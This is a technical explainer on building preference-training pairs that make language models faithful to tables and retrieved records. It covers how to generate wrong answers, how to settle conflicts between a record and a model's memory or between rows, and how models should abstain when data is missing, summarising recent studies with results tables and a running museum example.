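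In training on ToTTo, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell at low values, and the model began to repeat itself. The two answers are so alike at these values that the model can't easily make one less likely without the other. At high values, the scores stayed close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. The rejected answer is barely related to the input, so the model can separate it from the chosen one almost at once, and the pair then has little weight in the gradient. Faithfulness improved most around 0.5, where the probability of the chosen answers held steady and that of the rejected answers fell more gradually.

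Duong and colleagues therefore searched only between 0.4 and 0.6, and picked the best value for each dataset on validation data. For Llama-2-7B, this was 0.5 on ToTTo, FeTaQA and WebNLG, and 0.6 on E2E. For the 13B model, it was 0.1 lower on all four. The range is specific to this set-up because it depends on how far the pretrained model's output strays without the input.

In *RAC*, Kebir, Guigue and colleagues (2026) changed that part of the method. Their model's task was to write a clarifying question for a search engine user, based on retrieved passages. A raw pretrained model often wrote something that wasn't a question, so they replaced it with a model fine-tuned on the same task without the passages. That model writes well-formed questions about things the passages may not contain. Similarly, a model trained to write museum descriptions from a name alone would always supply a plausible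 architect and year.

With these harder rejected answers and $\alpha = 0.7$, the system scored 52.41 on a measure of agreement with the passages, compared with 50.81 when the raw pretrained model supplied the errors. Supervised fine-tuning without any DPO scored 51.32, so training on the raw model's errors was slightly worse than no preference training, at least on this one dataset of prose passages. The gains from the harder answers are small, but the change takes little extra work.

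### Having other models write wrong reasoning

In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, Singh, Su and Howard (2026) built 1,920 pairs for questions whose answers require combining two database tables. Each answer is a *reasoning trace*, a numbered list of steps that ends in a result. GPT-4o wrote the correct traces, and the researchers kept the roughly 58% whose result matched the known answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote each correct trace in the same format, with plausible errors in numbers, logic or entities.

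In one pair, the task is to total the prices of products that have a certain attribute and belong to level 8 of a catalogue. Two products have the attribute, but one is in level 9. The correct trace checks the level and answers 687.59. The wrong trace skips the check, adds both prices and answers 1,303.81. Both prices are in the table, so a builder couldn't make this error by replacing one value with an unsupported one.

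Singh and colleagues trained three models with Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), whose loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

CPO drops the reference model from the DPO loss and adds a second term that raises the probability of the chosen trace. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of questions about tables.

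| Model | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned on correct traces | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 25.0% | 30.5% | 16.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 8B | 23.5% | 23.8% | 26.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 28.8% | 21.8% | 33.0% |

Two of the three models did worse with DPO on the same pairs than with fine-tuning on answers alone. Good wrong answers are evidently not enough if the loss lets the model become less likely to produce the correct trace. CPO's lead isn't a clean measure of how much the wrong traces help, because the second term of its loss trains the model further on the correct ones. This extra training probably explains only part of the gain, since the models had already trained on the correct traces for ten epochs (passes through the data).

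Singh and colleagues also found that pairs worked better when different models wrote the correct and the wrong traces. They suggest that traces from one model are too similar in style for the student to tell apart. This is a little worrying, because the student can learn to use style as a shortcut for telling correct traces from wrong ones. The wrong traces had a vocabulary of 8,064 words and a median length of 68 tokens, compared with 5,799 words and 60 tokens for the correct ones. The trained models did answer new questions more accurately, so they can't have learned style alone, but a builder who copies this design should have both models write some correct and some wrong traces.

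### Letting a detector find the model's errors

The errors in these traces still come from Gemini, not the model in training. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) used the model's own errors. The model read a note about a hospital stay and wrote a summary for the patient. A *hallucination detector* then marked passages that the note didn't seem to support, and the model revised them, in several rounds if necessary. The first draft became the rejected answer and the final revision became the chosen one.

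Clinicians counted the hallucinations in the resulting summaries. Llama 3.1 8B produced 29 with a prompt alone and 15 after DPO on these pairs. Fine-tuning on summaries written by clinicians raised the count to 57. Clinicians draw on more than the hospital-stay note, so their summaries contain facts that the model's input lacks, and fine-tuning probably taught the model to invent similar ones. SCOPE could have the same problem because it uses the dataset's answer as the chosen answer without checking it against the input.

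After DPO training, unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8. When the model revised its summaries using the same detector and no training, contradictions fell to 1, so the detector isn't clearly the cause. With counts this small, the difference could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that builders should count contradictions and additions separately, because the total can fall even if one of them doesn't.

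A detector's mistakes become mistakes in the pairs. If it flags a supported statement, the model may delete it, and training then favours the less complete summary. If it misses an error, that error can remain in both answers. The problem may get worse as models improve. When Lakara and colleagues had their trained summarizers look for hallucinations in their own output, the larger and more faithful models were worse at finding them.

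### Sampling from the current model

The most direct source of realistic errors is the model being trained. A builder asks it the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and keeps one answer the data supports and one it doesn't, so both are on-policy.

Sampling a model's own answers works best for questions that it sometimes gets wrong. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, eight attempts will include a wrong one for about 15% of questions. At a 0.5% chance, this falls to about 4%, so a good model yields few pairs. A question that the model always gets wrong yields none, because there is no supported answer to use as the preferred one.

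Adding misleading context to a question can provoke more errors. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) does this and uses the model's wrong response as the rejected answer. Where possible, the chosen answer is the same model's correct response to the question without that context. For the museum, the misleading context might be a visitor's comment that gives the wrong year. When both answers come from the same model, they avoid the difference in style that two authors would introduce.

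Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO needs on-policy answers. Their argument starts from the objective behind DPO, which is to maximize reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

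$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y)$$

The sum runs over all possible answers, and $\Delta(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss. If the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, any model that produces it regularly has a large KL divergence from the reference model. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can't teach the model such an answer, even a correct one written by an expert.

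They also describe how this happens during training. Suppose an expert's ten-word answer has a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the reference model. A few steps of training might raise its log-ratio to +20 and lower the rejected answer's to −20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.018, so training on this pair nearly stops. The expert's answer still has a probability of only about $5 \times 10^{-22}$, so the model will never write it.

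Their claim that such an answer can never be learned is too strong. It holds when the reference probability is exactly zero, but a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. A 100-token answer has a total probability near $10^{-30}$ even if the model gives each token a 50% chance, so the average per token is a better guide to whether an answer is on-policy.

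Their remedy, OPA-DPO, adds a step before DPO. GPT-4V corrects the model's answers with as few changes as possible, and supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and reference answers makes the model more likely to produce both. DPO then starts from the fine-tuned model. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, the share of descriptions with hallucinations was as follows.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning step only | DPO only | Both |
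|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.8% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 12.8% |

The combination clearly worked better than either part. It also made the models more cautious. The 7B model's descriptions covered 47.9% of the objects in the images, down from 51.6%.

Yang and colleagues also compare earlier methods. POVID, which inserts errors into correct descriptions, left the 7B model's rate almost unchanged at 34.3%. RLAIF-V, which samples both answers from the model, lowered it to 16.2%. These methods used different data, so where the answers came from may not be the only cause of the difference. HSA-DPO is a counterexample. It trains on corrected answers without the extra fine-tuning step, yet it reached 13.4% with the 13B model.

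All of this evidence comes from models that describe images, and it may apply less strongly to structured data. Correcting one year in a sentence the model wrote leaves nearly every token on-policy, and the right year is in the input for the model to copy. SCOPE's first stage also fine-tunes the model on answers of the same kind as the later chosen ones, which partly brings those answers on-policy already.

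### Realism and control

Sampling shows which errors a model makes and how often, but the builder can't choose which kind to get. If a model gets units wrong once in a thousand answers, a sampled dataset will contain very few unit errors, even if they matter most to the users. With editing, the builder can make half the pairs about units and know which field each error concerns.

SCOPE is between the two. The builder uses $\alpha$ to control how much of the answer is wrong, but can't choose which part. SCOPE also imitates only one cause of error, guessing without looking at the input. A model that reads a wide table may copy a value from the wrong column, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The pretrained model isn't given the table, so it could reproduce this error only by chance. An editing program can easily produce it by putting the museum's floor area where its opening year should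 be.

None of these experiments compares edited, mixed and on-policy errors on the same structured data with the same loss, so choosing between them is partly a matter of judgement. A sensible start is to sample a few hundred answers from the model, check them against their source records and count each kind of error. The builder can use these errors directly if there are enough of them. Otherwise, the builder can still use the counts to choose realistic edits, and can add rare but serious errors by hand.

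## Which answer is right when the input conflicts with itself or with what the model learned?

Editing and sampling both produce wrong answers for a correct record. If the record may be wrong, the builder can't simply copy the chosen answer from it. A conflict can arise in three ways, and each needs its own rule.

| Conflict | Museum example | What the rule has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The record contradicts what the model learned | The record gives 1913, and the model learned 1931 | Whether to report the record or question it |
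| The record is itself wrong | One day's tickets are 120 adult, 80 child and 2,000 in total | When to correct a value and when to leave the row out |
| Two parts of the record disagree | One row gives 1931 and another gives 1913 | Which row to use, or whether to report both |

A record can contradict the model's memory and still be right. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a passage that names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, while the model learned that it was Andy Jassy. A model that relied on its memory would give an outdated answer. In the museum's case, the record may contain a typing error and the memory may be right. In both cases, the model has only a record that differs from what it learned, so telling it to give the correct answer doesn't settle whether it should follow the record or its memory.

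### Following the input every time

Bi and colleagues chose the simplest rule, that the right answer always follows the input. They built the preference pairs for Context-DPO and a test called ConFiQA in five steps.

1. Collect true facts. They took 30,295 triples about 5,042 entities from Wikidata, and chose popular entities so that the models would know the facts.
2. Link the facts into paths, such as the one from Bobby Moore through his country of citizenship to its head of state.
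3. Replace the object of a triple with another of the same type, such as one country with another.
4. Write the passage. GPT-4 described each subject in prose that contained the true fact, and the researchers then swapped in the false one. If they had requested a false passage directly, the model might have ignored or contradicted the false fact.
5. Write the two answers. A template turns each triple into a sentence, and a last sentence gives the final answer.

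The chosen answer depends on how many facts change. If only Moore's citizenship changes, the path continues through true facts about the United States to Joe Biden, whom the dataset lists as the country's head of state. If both facts change, the path ends at Željko Komšić, as in the earlier example. Charles III is the rejected answer in both cases.

The table shows how Llama 3 8B answered single-fact questions after different treatments.

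| Treatment | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the memorized answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 44.3% |
| Better of two prompts that encourage use of the passage | 32.7% | 30.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the faithful answers | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| DPO | 69.7% | 12.7% |

On the hardest questions, where several linked facts were all replaced, the rate of following the passage rose from 21.7% to 48.9%. Prompts worked better on the older Llama 2 7B, raising its rate on single-fact questions from 61.5% to 77.3%, but DPO raised it to 92.3%.

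The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less convincing than it looks. Fine-tuning changed the single-fact rate by less than two points in all four models that Bi and colleagues tried, which is odd because the training answers all follow one fixed pattern that a model should learn quickly. The fine-tuning may have been too light. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need this training less. In the 2026 experiments by Kochelka and colleagues, altered triples lowered faithfulness only slightly.

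### The objection to always following the input

If a real database listed Bobby Moore as an American, most users would want to be told that something was wrong. Context-DPO instead trains the model to repeat the error rather than give the true answer. Both answers in a pair follow the same template, so they don't differ in style. But the chosen answer is always false and the rejected one is always true, so a model could also lower the loss by making true answers less likely, whatever the passage contains.

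Bi and colleagues looked for this kind of damage with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over common falsehoods when it isn't given a passage. Llama 3's accuracy at picking the single best answer rose from 40.8% to 41.4%, and the largest drop among the four models was two points, so the training doesn't seem to make models less truthful in general. But the test doesn't measure how a trained model handles a false passage that it should question.

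In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) argue that no fixed rule can be right in every case. Their test, GRACE, gives each question four versions of the same piece of a knowledge graph. One version is intact, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one replaces the true fact with a false one, and one contains both the true and the false fact. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

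Suppose the graph's answer is right in a share $\pi$ of cases. A rule that ignores $\pi$ then has the average score

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S_{\text{right}} + (1-\pi)\,S_{\text{wrong}},$$

which is a straight line between its score on right graphs and its score on wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the graph scored 64 to 72 on intact graphs and −57 to −74 on graphs with a false fact. Astute RAG, a method that starts from the model's memory, scored 40 and −8. If we take 70 and −65 as typical of the methods that follow the graph, the two lines cross at $\pi \approx 0.66$. Following the graph is better only if about two thirds of its answers are right.

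Context-DPO's rule therefore suits preference pairs built from a well-kept museum catalogue, but not pairs built from a table scraped from the web. Checking a few hundred records against a trusted source would show which of these a dataset resembles.

Measuring how much the record changes the model's answer helps to detect a conflict between them, but a builder can't use it to decide which answer to choose. Pham and Tran measured the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's predictions with and without the graph. The difference was larger for false graphs than for intact ones. But among false graphs, it averaged 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't.

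Their own system takes $\pi$ as a setting. It estimates the probability $P$ that a candidate answer from the graph is right, under the share $\pi_0 = 0.25$ of intact graphs in its training data, and then adjusts it:

$$\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit} \pi - \operatorname{logit} \pi_0, \qquad \operatorname{logit} q = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the user sets $\pi$ to 0.75, an answer's $P$ rises from 0.4 to about 0.86. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds one half, and otherwise abstains. It scored 45.3 on GRACE, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. But the system helps only if the model knows something useful. On questions about housing law, which the model mostly got wrong, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for a model that only read the supplied text.

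A user can change this setting without retraining anything. Context-DPO has no such setting, because training puts its rule into the model's weights.

### Choosing whichever answer is true

A builder can choose whichever answer is true, rather than always choosing the input's answer. Retrieval Preference Optimization (*RPO*; Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) does this for questions with retrieved passages. The model answers each question twice, once with the passages and once without. The method keeps only the questions on which exactly one answer is correct, and uses that answer as the chosen one. The resulting pairs reward using the passages on some questions and ignoring them on others.

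The answer from memory creates a difficulty. The model wrote it without the passages, but in training the passages are part of the input, and with them in view the model may give that answer a very low probability. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO may then fail to make it the model's first choice. They add a term to the loss that concerns the passages themselves:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D \mid x)}\right)$$

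Here $x$ is the question, $D$ is the text of the passages and $|D|$ is its length. The sign is positive if the chosen answer is the one based on the passages, and negative otherwise. Training therefore makes helpful passages more probable given the question and unhelpful ones less probable. But the model can lower this loss by changing only the probability of the passages, without improving either answer.

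With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on Natural Questions, the training dataset, was 22.0% before training, 43.5% with DPO and 45.3% with DPO plus the extra term. Most of the gain evidently came from the pairs and the fine-tuning before them. The extra term mattered more in a test on another dataset where every retrieved passage was wrong. Accuracy in that test was 18.6% before training, 19.3% with DPO and 23.5% with DPO plus the extra term, so even the best model answered more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly.

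*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (August 2026) takes a different approach, using one pair of answers in four contexts. (The method's acronym is SCOPE, but it has no connection with the SCOPE of Duong and colleagues.) One of its questions concerns a drive to a town 200 km away and back, in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, with fuel at $2 a litre. The right answer is $48, and someone who forgets the return journey gets $24. The question appears in four versions:

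- clean, with nothing added;
- misleading, with a note that the official answer key gives 24;
- correct, with a note that the key gives 48;
- irrelevant, with a note that the key leaves this entry blank.

The researchers look for questions that the model gets right in the clean version and wrong in the misleading one, and pair one of the model's correct responses with its wrong one. They then attach this pair to all four versions of the question and train with ordinary DPO, giving each version a quarter of the weight. Of 5,000 questions, 1,393 were usable for Qwen3 4B and 2,360 for Llama 3.2 3B.

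The table gives accuracy on 1,000 other questions. Of the questions the model answered correctly in the clean version, the last column gives the share it got wrong in the misleading version.

| Model and treatment | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Lost to misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
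| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| DPO, misleading version only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| DPO, all four versions | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
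| DPO, misleading version only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| DPO, all four versions | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

After training on misleading notes alone, Llama answered 70.9% of questions correctly with no note, but only 56.4% when the note contained the right answer. A model that ignored notes would have scored about the same on both, so Llama seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer a note suggests. Adding the other three versions to the training data corrected this.

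However, the four versions do not require the model to use correct notes. The chosen answer is the same in all of them, so a model could satisfy every pair by ignoring the notes and solving the problem itself. The trained models still benefited from correct notes, which raised Llama's accuracy by 8.0 points over the clean version, compared with 9.0 points before training.

The full method has a modest advantage over simpler treatments. For Qwen, a warning in the prompt reduced the losses from 35.0% to 18.3%, and the full method reduced them to 16.3%. The researchers trained with a single random seed, so the two-point gap could be due to chance.

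False notes mislead models most when they look official. Untrained Qwen lost 60.9% of its correct answers to false answer keys and 52.0% to false retrieved documents, but only 14.3% to a user's mistaken belief. Stronger models are also misled, but less often. GPT-5.5 lost 10.5% overall and 25.5% to retrieved documents. A database record probably resembles a retrieved document more than a user's opinion.

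Choosing the true answer works for questions that a model can answer by itself, such as arithmetic problems, but not for questions about a private database. A model can't work out when the fictional Harrow Quay Museum opened, so training it to prefer the truth over the record would only reward guessing. For the model to question a record, the input has to contain a reason to do so.

### Putting reliability into the data

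Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject* (September), express that reason as a number. In their experiments, the model first receives several clues that favour one of two answers, and the strength of the clues determines the probability $p$ that this answer is right. A second source then asserts the other answer. The model should resist if the source gives no grounds, change its answer if the source is reliable, and reject the assertion if the source is right only half the time.

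The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs whose labels didn't depend on reliability. Some pairs rewarded the model for keeping its answer when a bare assertion contradicted it, and others rewarded it for changing its answer in response to reasoned testimony. They varied the weight of the second group.

| Weight on changing the answer | Followed a reliable source | Rejected an unreliable source | Resisted bare assertions |
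|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |
| Untrained model | 67% | 52% | 16% |

The model resists the input too much at a low weight and accepts it too readily at a high one, and no weight makes it follow the reliable source and reject the unreliable one. The model could partly tell the two apart before this training, but the training removed that ability. Context-DPO's pairs are like the second group here, since they always reward following the input and contain no information about its reliability.

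Yang and Yeung then made the label depend on the source's reliability. The source now includes the probability $r$ that it is right. If the first answer has probability $p$ without the source, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and a source that gives the other answer multiplies them by $(1-r)/r$. The other answer is therefore more likely exactly when $r > p$. For example, suppose the clues favour 1931 as the museum's opening year, 1913 is the only alternative, and a source with $r = 0.75$ gives 1913. Then 1913 is the more likely answer only if the probability of 1931 based on the clues alone is below 0.75.

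- If $p = 0.7$, the odds of 1931 fall from 2.33 to 0.78, so the model should change its answer.
- If $p = 0.8$, they fall from 4 to 1.33, so it should keep its answer.

The same source requires a change in one case but not the other, so a model can't succeed by memorizing which values of $r$ to follow. It has to compare $r$ with the strength of the clues.

Training used DPO plus a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer. Averaged over three runs, the model made the right decision in 84% of cases, and the reliability needed to change its answer rose with $p$.

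| Treatment | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 0.72 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers | 0.50 |
| DPO, with both decisions shown on the same items | 0.85 |
| DPO, with each decision shown on different items | 0.80 |
| IPO, a preference method with a different loss | 0.86 |

A model can't lower its average loss on the intact and the altered museum record without reading them, so the two versions are useful together. But Yang and Yeung's control with different items suggests that the intact and altered records needn't describe the same museum, as long as the dataset contains plenty of both kinds. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* found that replacing its matched pairs with "unmatched and random" ones raised Qwen's losses from 16.3% to 23.6%, which seems to conflict with that result. However, the random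 pairs may have disrupted more than the matching. Using both versions of each record is the safer choice, and it takes little extra work when a program does the editing.

The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of correct decisions rose from 60% to an average of 87%. The model usually kept its answer when a "senior expert" with an audited accuracy of 50% disagreed, so it wasn't simply favouring impressive sources.

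However, what Qwen learned about reliability did not transfer well to every format or value. After training on decimals such as 0.75, it made 81% of decisions correctly when reliability was given as a percentage, but only 43% when it was given as a count such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". It made 66% correctly with decimal values that were missing from the training data. Training data should therefore express reliability in the form that the real database uses and cover its whole range.

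A more serious problem is that the model relied on each source's claim about itself. When an independent audit contradicted that claim, the trained model followed the audit in only 25% of cases, compared with 46% for the untrained model. In a database, a row with an inflated confidence score could therefore override a separate table of audited error rates. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training examples in which the audit contradicts the source's claim, but they haven't tested this.

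### When other cells reveal the error

Sometimes a record contains evidence that one of its values is wrong. Zhang and colleagues count an error as critical only if it can affect the answer to the question. A misspelt street name doesn't matter to someone asking about visitor numbers, so correcting it doesn't improve the chosen answer. For critical errors, their rule is to correct what the table allows and leave out the other affected rows, which leads to definite answers. Suppose a user asks for the museum's average daily visitors from this table.

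| Day | Adults | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 120 | 80 | 2,000 |
| Tuesday | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Wednesday | 130 | (blank) | −50 |

Monday's total should be 200, because the other two cells add up to that. Wednesday's total is impossible, and nobody can recover it because the number of children is missing. The chosen answer is therefore 220, the average of 200 and 240. Good rejected answers include 730, the average of the three totals as they stand, and 240, from a model that also leaves out Monday even though its total is recoverable. The chosen answer should also mention that it corrects Monday's total and leaves out Wednesday's, so that the user can check both changes.

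Models often miss errors in a table, and how often depends on where the rows with errors are. Zhang and colleagues moved the rows with critical errors from the beginning of the table to the end and changed nothing else. The share of tables in which the model found all of these rows rose from 43.9% to 60.6% for GPT-5 Mini and from 61.1% to 72.8% for Qwen Plus. Spreading the rows out, instead of keeping them close together, lowered the share by 8 to 16 points in the three models they tested. These figures are for models that read the table without running code; the effect of position was smaller when models ran code.

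If a builder always adds the damaged row at the end, most cases will be easy and the model may learn to check only the end of the table. Shuffling each table's rows avoids this if the question doesn't depend on their order.

### When two rows disagree

Suppose the museum has two rows, and both have a source and a date of entry.

| Opened | Source | Entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | City archive | 2019 |
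| 1913 | Visitor's form | 2024 |

Four reasonable rules produce four different pairs.

| Rule | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report the conflict | "The city archive gives 1931, but a visitor's form gives 1913" | "1931" |
| Use the newer row | "1913" | "1931" |
| Use the more reliable source | "1931" | "1913" |
| Abstain | "The record does not settle the opening year" | "1931" |

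Before applying any of these rules, the builder should check that the rows conflict. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), experts examined the search results for 458 questions and found no conflict in 161 cases, including ones where the sources differed only in precision, such as "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" for the sailing of the Titanic. In another 115, the sources gave different answers that could all be true. For example, a search for when Toyota started returned 1933, 1937 and 1955, which refer to different parts of the company's history. Likewise, the museum's collection might have opened in 1913 and its present building in 1931. The best answer would then give both years and explain them, without describing the rows as contradictory. Training should also include pairs with rows like these, or the model may learn to report a conflict whenever two cells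 differ.

When sources really conflict, Cattan and colleagues recommend a response for each cause. The model should use the newer source if one is outdated, summarize the debate neutrally if experts disagree, and disregard a source that is plainly wrong. The researchers based these recommendations on how they think a person would respond, not on a test with users. The evidence is also uneven, with 62 cases of outdated information and only five of misinformation.

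Using the newer row makes sense for facts that change, such as the museum's director or its ticket price. The opening year doesn't change, so the entry from 2024 isn't more likely to be right just because it is newer. A builder can mark each field as changeable or fixed and use the newer row only for changeable fields.

For fixed facts, the source matters more. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model's scores to rank sources by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. It gives more weight to criteria on which the sources differ more. This is questionable in a case like the museum's, where the entry dates differ but are irrelevant to the answer. According to the paper, consistency can also favour a wrong majority, and this criterion added only 2.1% to accuracy.

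Models favour some sources over others without special training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one attribute of a fictional person, place or product, so the models could not rely on memorised facts. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. In the museum example, they would probably favour the city archive.

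This preference reversed when the researchers showed one social media user's table twice. All 13 models then favoured that table over the government's. Naming two users above a single copy of the table had much less effect, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

Repeating an answer in several rows should add support for it only if the rows are independent. Suppose two rows that are each right 70% of the time give 1931, a third row that is right 80% of the time gives 1913, and no other year is possible. If the rows are independent, the odds of 1931 are $(0.7/0.3)^2 \times (0.2/0.8) \approx 1.36$, so 1931 is the better answer. If the second row is a copy of the first, the odds are $(0.7/0.3) \times (0.2/0.8) \approx 0.58$, and 1913 is better. Merged databases often contain copies, so the input should show where each row came from.

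Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated. When a government source competed with repeated information that had no source, this training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. Their loss did not use preference pairs, but a builder could aim for the same result by duplicating a row in some inputs and leaving the chosen answer unchanged.

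A model can abstain or report the conflict instead of choosing between the conflicting answers, but models seldom do either by themselves. Schuster and colleagues also ran their test with "Can't be answered" as an option. When the tables had no named sources, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%, although nothing in the input favoured either table. The highest probability was 59.4%, for Qwen2.5 32B. The questions were multiple choice and didn't let models reason before answering, so models that can do so may do better.

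How sure the model should be before it picks a row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and an abstention scores zero, the model should answer when its probability of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. Pham and Tran use a threshold of one half, which corresponds to $c = 1$. For a drug dose, where a mistake might be nine times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold is 0.9.

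There is little evidence for choosing between the four rules. None of these studies trains a model with DPO on contradictory rows and compares the rules, and most use separate documents or tables instead of rows in one record. I expect reporting the conflict to be the best default when people read the answer, because it gives them both values and lets them judge the sources. A program that needs a single year can't use such an answer, so its builder has to rank the sources in advance and have the model abstain when the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict.

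## What should the model be taught to say when the information is missing?

If a builder deletes the museum's opening year, the chosen answer can't contain a year. "I don't know" would be honest but not much help to the user. The best abstention depends on what is missing. If one cell is blank, a curator may be able to fill it in, but if the database has no column for opening years, the user has to look somewhere else.

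### Four ways to lack an answer

Suppose a table of museums has columns for name, architect and opening year, and one row is for the Harrow Quay Museum. A builder can turn the question "When did the Harrow Quay Museum open?" into four kinds of unanswerable item.

| What is missing | How to make it | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cell's value | Blank the year in this row | "The opening year is blank for this museum" |
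| The field | Delete the column for every museum | "The database has no opening years" |
| The entity | Delete the museum's row and all references to it | "The database has no entry for this museum" |
| Nothing, but the question is out of scope | Ask "Will the museum be busier next year?" instead | "The database has no forecasts, only facts about museums" |

In the first three cases, "1931" is the natural rejected answer. In the last, it would be an invented forecast. When the entity is missing, the chosen answer must be about the database only. "There is no Harrow Quay Museum" would be another unsupported answer, because a museum can exist without being in the table. (A list of tools can also lack the function that a request needs.)

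A database query can separate some of these cases automatically. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) uses two labels for questions to a knowledge base. If the knowledge base lacks a type or relation that the question needs, no valid query exists and the label is "No Knowledge". If a valid query exists but returns nothing because an entity or fact is missing, the label is "No Answer". In the museum table, a query for the opening year fails if the column is gone, but runs without finding a year if the cell is blank or the row is gone.

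*Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (2022) describes a dataset made by deleting entity types from a knowledge base, then relations, then entities and finally single facts. Deleting a relation or an entity also requires deleting every fact that contains it, and deleting an entity type also removes every entity that has no other type.

### When the answer survives the deletion

If a second table lists each architect's works, and Ines Varga's entry includes "Harrow Quay Museum, 1931", the model can still answer the question after the year is blanked in the museum table. A pair that rewards abstention here would teach the model to refuse questions it can answer.

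In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how often systems still answer correctly when facts are missing. They ran 13 systems on questions that came with small knowledge graphs, before and after removing about 30% of the facts in each graph. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both wrong and missing answers. Removing facts at random lowered F1 by 2 to 12 points. Removing the facts closest to the answer lowered it by 10 to 21 points, but Qwen2.5 14B still scored 73, down from 90.

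When the facts closest to the answer were removed, four language models lost an average of 26.7 points with small graphs but only 7.4 with large ones, which probably offer more alternative routes to the answer. A builder therefore can't label a question unanswerable just because some relevant facts are gone. These scores don't show exactly how many questions remained answerable, because the models may also have remembered some answers.

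Indirect evidence can also make an answer likely without proving it. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) prompts a model to infer missing relations from paths through other facts. For preference pairs, a stricter rule is safer, and the builder should treat a question as answerable only if the remaining facts determine the answer. If Varga's other buildings all opened between 1928 and 1934, the museum probably opened around then too, but "1931" is still a guess because those dates don't determine the year.

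It also helps to keep the intact version of each item. Each unanswerable puzzle in *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) is a solvable puzzle with one example deleted. With matched versions like these, a model can't learn that questions on certain topics are always unanswerable.

### Columns that sound as if they should exist

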